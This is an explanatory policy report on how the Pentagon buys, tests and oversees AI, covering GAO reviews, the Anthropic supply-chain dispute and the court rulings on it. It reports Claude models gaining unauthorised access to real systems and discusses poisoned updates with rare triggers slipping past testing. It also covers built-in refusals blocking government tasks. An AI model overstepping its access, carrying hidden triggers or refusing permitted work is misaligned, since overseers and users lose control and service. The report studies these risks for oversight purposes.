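Their main proposal, which would keep much of the speed, is to make provisional security approvals the default for models that change often, and to check separately and independently whether a model can do its job. In their view, a model whose accuracy against human analysts has never been shown "has no business in a targeting cell". The department could combine this with the 30-day target by letting new models fill in travel forms immediately but keeping them out of targeting until they pass the check. The January strategy doesn't distinguish between uses in this way. It calls for rapid model updates "across all echelons" and for GenAI.mil's models to be available at every level of classification.

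## What solicitations and contracts ask vendors to prove

Pentagon guidance can direct staff to check an AI model's output, but a vendor's duties come from its contract. Suppose the Army wants software that finds vehicles in drone video. If the contract requires only "a computer vision capability that detects vehicles", the vendor can meet it with software that detects some of them, and the Army learns little about how well the software works. A stricter contract might require the software to find at least 80% of vehicles in images the vendor has never seen, and at least 70% of its detections to be correct. It might also require separate results for desert, forest and snow, and a new test after every update. The Army would then learn where the software fails, and could reject a version that didn't meet the requirements.

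The Army has to choose between these wordings before it knows which vendor will win. A vendor may agree to let testers examine its model or training data while it is still competing for the work, but it has much less reason to agree once it has signed the contract.

### GAO's review of 13 purchases

GAO's April 2026 review of AI purchasing describes what happens when agencies leave such terms out. GAO studied 13 AI acquisitions at the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government. It read 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials responsible. The Pentagon's cases were Maven, the Air Force chatbot NIPRGPT, a targeting aid for a new Army combat vehicle, and Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared infrastructure and testing services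 for AI. GAO picked the 13 for variety, so the sample doesn't show how common each problem is across the government.

Officials described problems with finding experts, securing rights to data and intellectual property, defining requirements and contract terms, testing, slow purchasing procedures, and cost. Most of these problems affect what a buyer can find out as well as what it pays.

The shortage of experts does harm before an agency picks a vendor. Veterans Affairs officials buying software to help assess benefit claims said they struggled to write effective criteria for comparing bids because they had too little technical expertise. Such a team can still compare résumés and prices, but it may not know which accuracy figures to ask for.

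Haste can have the same effect. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities plan for disasters. Its officials would have missed their deadlines if they had written a new contract, so they used an existing one. This limited the AI terms they could add, and they couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

FEMA's contract for its damage-assessment tool didn't give the agency the rights to share the tool's output with state and federal partners, some of whom might have noticed errors in their own areas. Staff noticed the tool's trouble with types of dwelling but never recorded it. The agency had retired the tool by February 2026, which ended the immediate risk, but officials who consider another damage-assessment model will have no written account of what this one got wrong.

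In January 2023, Veterans Affairs retired a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, because the system didn't improve on existing methods enough to justify its cost. Here too, officials kept no record of the lessons, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

None of the four agencies required its buyers to record lessons, so these officials broke no rule. In June 2022 the Pentagon assigned the CDAO to develop a toolkit for buyers, with standard wording for solicitations, criteria for evaluating AI systems, and contract clauses on testing, monitoring and data rights. In September 2025 the toolkit was reportedly still under development. Officials at all four agencies told GAO that they'd had to work out on their own how to buy AI.

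Buyers are better at catching problems that are visible in the bid. Proposals for the AI on the Army's new combat vehicle included licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. Army officials saw the price and said no. Every bid includes a price, but most include an error rate only if the solicitation asks for one.

### What the White House budget office requires

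The main federal policy on buying AI is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (memo M-25-22). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending, issued it on 3 April 2025. It covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025.

Its firmest requirements are about procedure. Agencies must assemble a team with varied expertise to identify the risks of the purchase. Agencies must also work out the foreseeable uses of the system and, as far as practicable, whether any of these is "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Contracts must specify who owns what and include terms that protect privacy.

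OMB is much less strict about evidence. It tells agencies to seek demonstrations and tests in conditions close to real use "where practicable", so an agency that relied on a sales presentation could argue that a test had not been practicable. It "strongly" encourages agencies to write contracts around the results they want instead of the method. It also encourages them, where appropriate, to obtain documents that explain how a system works and let them track its performance.

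The memo describes a good test. According to GAO, OMB says agencies running an independent evaluation should use data that they have defined themselves, that the vendor can't access, and that resembles what the system will handle in use. But GAO lists testing before an award among the actions OMB encourages, so the memo is less clear about who has to run such a test.

Even this advice doesn't apply to the most dangerous military uses. OMB exempts the intelligence agencies and any AI bought as a component of a national security system, a legal category that includes weapons, intelligence and military command systems. Maven's computer vision work is probably exempt on both grounds, because an intelligence agency runs it and commanders use the results to choose targets. The memo probably does cover a chatbot for routine office work. The Pentagon can choose to apply the same tests to exempt systems,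 but the memo gives vendors no grounds to expect them.

### Relying on vendors' benchmarks

A buyer without its own test depends largely on the scores vendors report on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Benchmarks are easy to use and good for ruling out weak models. But vendors can choose which scores to report, and if the tasks are public, the answers may have been in a model's training data. The tasks may also have little to do with the buyer's work. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined universal tests for AI don't yet exist because AI services are too varied and complex.

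Most of the contracts GAO examined were for services, in which the vendor keeps supplying and updating the AI. Officials who ran some of the most sophisticated systems said the quality of a vendor's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms. Benchmark scores don't measure service quality, such as how quickly a vendor will retrain an Army model that has started to fail in snow.

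A buyer who picks the vendor with the highest score tends to overestimate its performance, even when every vendor reports honestly. Suppose five vendors offer truck detectors that all have a true detection rate of 80%, and each is scored on a separate set of 200 trucks. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, so the best of the five will score about 83% on average. The Army would then expect a detection rate about three points higher than the true one. It could correct this by testing the winner again on fresh images before signing.

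Such testing is feasible for at least some systems. GSA repeatedly runs the leading language models through the same set of tests, partly to see whether a new version justifies its often much higher price. This gives GSA its own results to compare with the vendors' claims.

### Demonstrations, trials and separate testers

The evidence the Pentagon demands of bidders varies a great deal from one purchase to another. At Falcon Peak, for example, a month-long exercise in September 2026, companies had to demonstrate their equipment for detecting and stopping drones in front of the buyer. Vincent (2026), in *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401's procurement plans after Falcon Peak*, reports that the military used test standards it had published earlier in the year, so it measured the same things for every product. The task force in charge promised the companies that it would buy some of the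 equipment, and it will share the results with all the services so they can compare vendors. The exercise took place along the US southern border, however, so the results may be a poor guide to how the equipment would perform in an Arctic winter.

A competition can also require bidders to pass demonstrations to stay in. A Court of Federal Claims (2025) ruling concerns one such Army technology competition, which had at least seven steps. Telesto, a losing company, alleged that its rival Accenture had faked a key part of its demonstration at the fourth step without the Army noticing, and that the Army then made the next demonstration easier. These are one competitor's claims, and the competition is not known to have involved AI. But the risk applies to AI, because a vendor can prepare a convincing output in advance. The buyer can reduce that risk with little effort by bringing its own inputs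 to the demonstration.

Under Project Linchpin, the Army has a separate contract for test and evaluation services, so it doesn't have to rely on developers for evidence about their own models. The 18th Airborne Corps's programme did much the same when it employed a company to test Maven's algorithms.

Of these approaches, trials to a common standard give the buyer the most comparable evidence when choosing a vendor. Separate testers can keep producing evidence after the award, so a programme could use both.

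### What vendors want and what the pathway leaves out

AI companies may avoid defence work if the Pentagon demands too much. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms of varying size and defence experience, then interviewed some of them about the reasons for their views. The firms found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting process. They preferred quick, flexible contracts that both sides could negotiate and revise, and disliked fixed requirements and rules that don't exist in the commercial market.

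This need not contradict the experience of Maven's officials, whose first contracts lacked clear requirements, because a contract can fix the measure of success and leave the method open. A vendor could use any model it liked and change it every week, as long as each version passed the Army's test on hidden images. Firms might still dislike such a test, since a poor result could embarrass them. Bowne's study examined firms' opinions of contracts, not the firms' products, so it can't settle whether flexible contracts produce more accurate systems. The Pentagon has since made other transaction agreements the default for software, which is close to what he recommended.

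Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined that software pathway from the buyer's side. They followed two hypothetical programmes through the planning phase, one buying an AI system and the other conventional software. At every point where a programme office has to write a document or make a decision, they checked whether the official guidance gave explicit, partial or no support for handling the ways AI differs from conventional software.

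The guidance covered cybersecurity and incremental delivery well. It offered weak advice or none on how to manage training data, how to trace a model's behaviour back to its data and design, when to retrain, and what to do about drift, the decline in performance as conditions change. The pathway's core instruction dates from October 2020, before the Pentagon was buying large language models for its whole workforce. Supplementary documents fill some of the gaps, but a programme office has to find them and work out how they apply.

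A comparison of documents can't show what programmes do, because a skilled team might add good terms on drift unprompted and a weak one might ignore explicit instructions. But the gaps Lugo and Davis found match the experience of GAO's officials, who had to invent their own terms. Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI branch to the existing pathway and putting the missing questions into the documents that every programme already has to write. This is probably more effective than another toolkit, because a team is less likely to overlook a blank section in its own test strategy.

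### "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality"

In October 2026 the Pentagon issued standard wording for AI solicitations, but on a narrower subject. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo from John Tenaglia, the department's head of contracting policy. The memo implements a 2025 executive order on "woke AI", and compliance with the White House's principles is mandatory.

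The order sets two principles for large language models. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids it to manipulate answers to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

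Tenaglia's memo comes with three templates. The first helps the office that needs the model choose what vendors must disclose, the second is solicitation wording that tells vendors which documents to submit, and the third is wording for the contract. Buyers can adapt all three to the risk of the purchase. The Pentagon must obtain enough information to judge whether a model complies, although it accepts that a reseller will usually know less than the company that developed the model. The templates mainly require documents, which can't show how often a model is wrong.

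The first principle would be fairly easy to test. Testers could write 500 questions based on the department's own work, including 100 that the available evidence can't settle, and keep them all from vendors. They would count the model's wrong answers to the 400 clear questions and how often it admitted uncertainty about the other 100. A model that hedged on everything would do well on the second count, so they would also have to count needless hedging on the clear questions. This test would catch many hallucinations, so an office worried about a model inventing regulations could use the truth-seeking clause to demand the error rate that other Pentagon guidance hasn't required.

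Neutrality is much harder to test. Testers could give a model matched requests, such as summarising the best arguments for a Republican bill and then for a Democratic one, and ask reviewers with different political views to rate the answers. A consistent gap in quality or refusals would be evidence of bias. But the reviewers may disagree about what counts as a dogma, and equal treatment isn't always accurate when the evidence favours one side. DEI is the order's only example, so testers might also check for bias in only one direction.

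The ban on *intentionally* encoding partisan judgements can't be checked by testing outputs alone, because the same slanted answer could come from a developer's instructions or from the text the model learned from. The Pentagon also needs documents, such as the developer's training guidelines and the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. Testers should use the version and settings that staff will use, since a change to those instructions can alter the answers.

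### AI that judges the bids

The Pentagon has also begun using AI to assess what vendors submit. The Falcon Peak task force put its trial data in a central store, where AI agents sort it and answer questions in plain English. Its director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, told Vincent that he could ask for a radar under $15,000 that detects small drones at one to four kilometres, and get a ranked table of everything tested in the past ten years. He added that the answer is only as good as the data. The common test standards are less than a year old, so a ten-year ranking may mix results that testers measured in different ways. For a fair comparison, a buyer would have to limit the question to recent trials or check how each result was measured.

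Other offices use AI on written proposals. Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* reports that the department has acknowledged using AI to help evaluate bids in several recent solicitations. In one, Special Operations Command reserved the right to use AI tools but said that final judgements would be made "exclusively by duly appointed Government personnel", according to Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* (2026). That promise covers only the last step, and Jessica Tillipman points out in the Yale Journal on Regulation that a tool that drafts lists of strengths and weaknesses can shape a decision even if everyone calls it advisory.

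A lawsuit over an Army contract for support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico may test this. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), which decided the losing company's first challenge, lists prices of $420.0 million for TRAX and $449.4 million for the winner, Southwest Range Services. Both companies received the top overall rating for mission capability, the most important factor. The official who chose the winner thought Southwest Range's proposal was better in the details and worth the extra $29.4 million.

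One of those details was wrong. The Army's evaluation board had assigned TRAX a weakness for planning to reorganise existing staff by mirroring the range's own structure. TRAX said its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section, and the Army conceded that it had assigned the weakness by mistake. GAO nevertheless denied the protest in May 2026. It reasoned that the deciding official had listed the weakness but hadn't relied on it when explaining his choice, and that the weakness fell under the less important part of the mission capability factor. GAO's decision doesn't mention AI.

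In late July TRAX sued, calling the weakness a "classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the board had checked. Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* reports that, according to the Army, the deciding official did not use AI to evaluate the proposals. TRAX says that the Army refused to say whether the board did, and that the official simply adopted the board's findings. If he did adopt them, avoiding AI himself would have done little to protect against an error in the board's report.

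There is little evidence that AI caused the mistake. Language models do invent references, but a tired person could also have seen the word "mirroring" in one section and attached it to another. GAO also found support in the winning proposal for several of the strengths that TRAX disputed, which is evidence against the board's report being full of inventions. Still, the board recorded only 15 strengths and weaknesses for the two companies under mission capability. Someone could have checked them all against the proposals in an afternoon, but apparently nobody checked thoroughly enough to catch this mistake.

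Another company, Salient CRGT, earlier made a similar accusation against a different part of the department but dropped it, seemingly because it lacked the information to prove it. No federal purchasing rule yet specifically governs the use of AI in evaluating bids. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) explains that agencies already have to document their conclusions and keep records that can support an award if a losing bidder protests. If TRAX's case survives a motion to dismiss, its lawyers may be able to demand the Army's records of whether and how the board used AI.

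## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over reliability and use

In early 2026 Anthropic said its language model, Claude, was not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and it refused a Pentagon contract that would have allowed that use. This was unusual, because companies that sell AI to the Pentagon usually argue about what their products can do. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon acted lawfully.

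### From the July 2025 contract to the label

Most of the detail comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out mostly undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July the CDAO gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Despite those limits, the department's counterintelligence agency granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

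The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "any lawful use" a standard term for the department's AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

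Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label on social media and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. By then the United States was at war with Iran and using Claude inside Maven.

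In May the Pentagon increased the number of AI vendors on its classified networks to eight. Amodei says Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on those networks.

### Reliability in autonomous weapons

Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that select and attack targets with no person involved. He wrote that they might prove critical to national defence and didn't oppose them in principle, but he said current frontier models, including Claude, were not reliable enough to run them. In a private email in January, he told the Pentagon that the restrictions came from Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave", including how they handle unusual cases and how they fail.

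Anthropic is well placed to know this because it trains and tests Claude. It also risked a large contract by saying so, which is some evidence that it was sincere. But neither the public statement nor the emails Lin describes give an error rate, and Amodei did not say how reliable a model would have to be. A gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship has an easier task than a drone that must tell soldiers from civilians in a town, so a model might be reliable enough for one and not the other.

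The Pentagon never publicly argued that Claude was reliable enough. At the February meeting Hegseth praised the model's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. Another vendor's silence is weak evidence, because that company may not have tested its model for weapons or may not want to lose the sale. The two sides were closer on autonomous weapons than their public statements suggested. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

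Neither side appears to have published a test of Claude in this role. But before each new Claude model goes into use, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. This gives the testers a human baseline, which Maven lacked in its early years. The results are not public, and Lin mentions none of them when describing the case for the label.

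Lin also records as undisputed that language models can produce answers their developers did not intend, and that this risk grows when the models act with little supervision. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These facts make the company's warning more plausible, but they don't measure how often Claude would attack the wrong target.

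### Who decides the permitted uses

Even a perfect reliability test would not have settled who has the authority to decide what the military does with a model. The Pentagon held that Congress makes the law, elected leaders and their appointees command the forces, and a supplier should not add prohibitions of its own. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, made the practical version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He objects to the "operational uncertainty" that results when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of software the military depends on.

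One exchange gave the Pentagon a good reason to worry. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders discussed exceptions to their restrictions at a meeting on 4 December, and that the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to get one. In his memo justifying the label, Michael called this an "approval role" in operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any such role beyond its usage policy, and she treated the call as an offer to make exceptions. But for a commander with minutes to act, having to call for an exception is much the same as having to get approval.

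Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. Its objection to mass surveillance was mostly about the law. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and argued that AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. Such surveillance could therefore be lawful only because Congress had not updated the law. This is a political argument, on which Anthropic's expertise in building models gives it no special authority. But the company also made a factual claim in the negotiations, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Testers could check this by giving the model narrow search tasks and counting the unnecessary records it gathered.

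Amodei also wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two restrictions had not yet held back military use of Claude. If he was right, the Pentagon was giving up little at the time by accepting them. It could still object that somebody has to decide what counts as "mass" surveillance or "autonomous" warfare in a borderline case. The "any lawful use" term gives that decision to the department but provides no evidence about which lawful uses the model can handle, so a buyer that insists on the term needs better tests of its own.

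In ordinary purchasing, a disagreement like this is easily resolved because the company can decline to sell on certain terms and the buyer can go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin agreed that the department was free to choose one. The lawsuits were about the penalties the department also imposed.

### Whether Anthropic could interfere with a fielded model

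Michael made the technical case for the label in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation if the company thought the military had crossed its red lines. He also warned of hidden biases and backdoors, and of "drift", in which Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

Two Anthropic executives replied in sworn declarations that the company hands a finished model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, and afterwards cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A deployed model is static, so it doesn't drift. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department tests and approves before use. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor can't intervene and Anthropic can't see the scores. The two disputed restrictions were only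 contract terms, which the company had no technical means of enforcing.

The Pentagon controls these systems and had strong reason to contradict this account if it was wrong, but it changed its own position instead. On 17 March Michael said in a sworn declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern".

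By then the concern was that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned update, a new version with hidden harmful behaviour. This is harder to rule out. If someone trained a model to sabotage its work only in response to a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 randomly chosen prompts would have only about a 1% chance of including the trigger. Lin noted that the Pentagon had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate, but a model could pass them and still contain a trigger this rare. The same is true of every other vendor's model, though, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box". Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

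A model can also fail a user without sabotage, because developers train models to refuse some requests. Lin describes a 2025 case in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A refusal might do much more harm in the middle of an automated military task. An "any lawful use" contract term would not prevent this, because it gives the user permission but doesn't retrain the model. The Pentagon would have to run realistic prompts through each version of the model and count the refusals.

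The declarations suggest that the department held two incompatible beliefs about Claude. Its testers approved each new model before deployment, so they presumably knew Anthropic could not quietly change one already in use, but Michael assumed in his memo that it could. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while negotiating the contract. He explained that reorganisations in 2025 had made his office responsible for assessing AI suppliers. A separate assessor might have asked the testers how the model worked. Anthropic could also have corrected the mistake, but it did not learn the basis for the label until after it sued.

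### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had denied it a chance to respond first, and had misused the law it relied on to apply the label. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She interpreted it as targeting covert acts and concluded that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary.

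She thought the evidence was weak. The record contained no supply chain concern about Anthropic from before the dispute became public, and Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The law also requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures, but she found only standard phrases saying that none were available.

The government's other actions also made its fear hard to believe. A few days before Hegseth called Anthropic a danger, he had threatened to declare it essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

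The government told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. If so, signing a contract would have made the Pentagon no safer. This weakens another possible reading of Michael's email, that he thought a signed contract would remove the danger.

*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the government's lawyers had also conceded that the label would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. Engineers can read and test code much more easily than they can inspect a model, so this exception is less at odds with a fear of sabotage by Claude's maker than it seems.

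### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, had a separate case about a second label and had already refused to suspend that label on 8 April. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order, in which the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

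At the hearing in May, two of the three judges focused on how unpredictable language models are. Judge Gregory Katsas said that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic makes a similar point. If nobody can predict how Claude will behave, that is a reason both to worry about depending on it and to keep it out of autonomous weapons. The same reasoning applies to the models that replaced Claude.

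Katsas and Rao upheld the label in September. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk covered by the law (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing operation overseas. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

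This reasoning doesn't depend on Anthropic having a remote switch, so it still applies even though Michael's original claim failed. A built-in refusal could disrupt an operation by itself. But the press accounts give no refusal rate for Claude Gov, and the one incident Lin describes involved the commercial model. The two courts also saw the overseas operation differently. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the label was applied, that Anthropic had no objection to how the military had used its tools there.

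Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* indicates that she disagreed about the law's definition of a supply chain risk. At the May hearing, she had called the decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by the company.

### How both rulings can stand

Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Lin struck down the label under section 3252 of title 10, which covers national security systems. The D.C. Circuit upheld the label under section 4713 of title 41, which is part of a 2018 act on supply chain security, as Anthropic's appeal brief (2026) explains. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the 2018 act lets an excluded company go directly to the D.C. Circuit, whereas Anthropic challenged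 the other label in a trial court in California. Appeals from that court go to a different appeals court, so the D.C. Circuit's decision doesn't automatically overturn Lin's.

The Pentagon can still use the remaining label to exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling removes the wider penalties, which were the government-wide ban and the order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

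The different laws don't explain every disagreement. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential. Lin thought the company should have had a hearing before the label took effect, but the appeals court was satisfied with prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the label. Lin was also judging broader measures, including the President's order, that came with openly hostile announcements.

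Much of the rest depends on deference. A court reviewing a military decision asks whether the agency's record could reasonably support it, and gives extra weight to the agency's predictions about national security. The court doesn't run its own tests or decide whether the military was right. The D.C. Circuit majority said that balancing the competing risks was up to the President and the secretary. Lin accepted that she owed the department deference, but found that it had stated no basis for suspecting sabotage that she could defer to. She also held that deference does not allow the government to override free speech. Neither ruling is evidence that Claude is reliable or unreliable. A department that understands a model poorly can still win such a case if the judges find other adequate support in its record.

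Both disputes may continue. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed it as open in mid-November. After Lin's ruling, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

### A vendor's warning as a negotiating position

Michael wrote that Anthropic was using the talks for its own public relations. The suspicion was reasonable, since a reputation for caution helps Anthropic sell Claude to other customers, and the company told the court that dropping its limits would betray its founding purpose. A vendor could describe any commercial or political preference as a safety limit. Refusing to bargain over such claims lets the Pentagon keep the same contract term for every supplier and avoid depending on each one's policies. The Pentagon has eight vendors on its classified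 networks, so it can also replace one that refuses.

But a warning can serve a company's interests and still be true. Anthropic had imposed the same two limits before the dispute, which suggests it did not invent them as a bargaining tactic. Amodei's claim was about all frontier models, so a replacement could have the same weakness. If the Pentagon treats the warning only as a demand, it may switch vendors without checking for that weakness.

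Punishing a vendor for giving a warning may also discourage other vendors from giving one. Trade associations told the Northern District of California court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies said the government's actions would chill professional debate. These groups have interests of their own, and nobody has shown that vendors are now hiding faults. But if vendors did give fewer warnings, the lack of a warning would be weaker evidence that a product is fit for use. If, for example, 50 of 100 products were unfit for a certain military use and vendors warned the Pentagon about 40 of those, ten of the 60 products without a warning would be unfit, or one in six. If fear cut the number of warnings to ten, 40 of the 90 products without a warning would be unfit, or almost half. Hegseth's remark that other vendors had raised no concerns would then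 be much less reassuring.

The Pentagon could have refused Anthropic's terms and still asked for the tests behind them. Its own evaluators already had Claude, realistic prompts and human answers for comparison, so they could have tried to reproduce the failures and then run the same tasks on the other vendors' models. Anthropic says it offered to work with the department to make these systems more reliable, and that the department did not accept.

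## The Pentagon's testing and oversight offices

The Pentagon can check a warning like Anthropic's only if it employs people who know how to test a language model. Those people must also record their findings and report them to someone who can act on them. An institution can lose this ability even if its testing rules don't change.

Staff turnover alone can erase an institution's knowledge of a model's faults. Suppose only two engineers know that a model fails in fog, neither has written it down, and each has a 30% chance of leaving in any year. If they leave independently, the chance that both have gone after three years is (1 − 0.7³)², or about 43%. In a mass layoff, both may leave on the same day, with no time to tell a successor. The institution then goes on using the model in fog, and has also lost two people who might have found other faults.

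### GAO's October 2026 review

"Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The department adopted a set of ethical principles in February 2020, added six "tenets" on matters such as governance in May 2021, and in 2022 published a plan with 64 lines of work. It did this partly because it expected staff to adopt AI faster if they trusted it. GAO reviewed the department's progress in October 2026.

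The department doesn't have a full count of its AI systems. CDAO officials told GAO that the true total was probably higher than the 378 reported uses, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in AI through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. In 2023 the department authorised ten posts for this work, including an AI ethicist. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported that the division had filled only three by February 2026. That is one person for every 126 reported uses of AI. The ratio exaggerates the division's workload, because the armed services and defence agencies have to apply the policy to their own systems, and the division mainly supports them. But this support is also behind schedule. In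 April 2026, almost four years after the plan came out, 29 of its 64 lines of work were unfinished.

CDAO officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies while the department was restructuring it. The division may even have lost staff since February. Kane and Chaudhry write that it began developing clearer testing processes in the spring, then lost people to a buyout programme and an order to return to the office. Replacing them is slow because a new engineer can wait most of a year for a security clearance.

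#### The council that stopped meeting

Since May 2021 the Responsible AI Working Council has been the department's permanent forum for staff working on these problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan. The Air Force, which was building its own oversight structure, struggled to find out what others had done.

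CDAO officials said they had been busy with other priorities, including the generative AI toolkit and a government-wide effort on AI risk. The CDAO published the toolkit in December 2024, so work on the toolkit is a weak explanation for most of the gap unless it continued afterwards. The council still has no charter setting out its members' responsibilities or how often they must meet, and GAO warned that the council could lapse again.

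GAO recommended that the department write a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both in an email, but GAO still lists them as open and gives no completion date.

#### The survey of ten uses

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including all the armed services except the Coast Guard, and asked each about one use of AI, such as automatic target recognition or AI agents. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, mostly while the council was not meeting.

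In four of the ten cases, respondents said that none of the system's requirements matched a Responsible AI tenet. Those systems may still have had relevant requirements, since a contract could demand an 80% detection rate in snow without its managers connecting that to a tenet.

The answers about monitoring are more worrying. Three respondents didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. The other seven said they planned to have someone do this, but GAO's question did not establish that the monitoring worked. Four offices had not identified the operational risks of their system, so the people monitoring it may not know which failures to look for.

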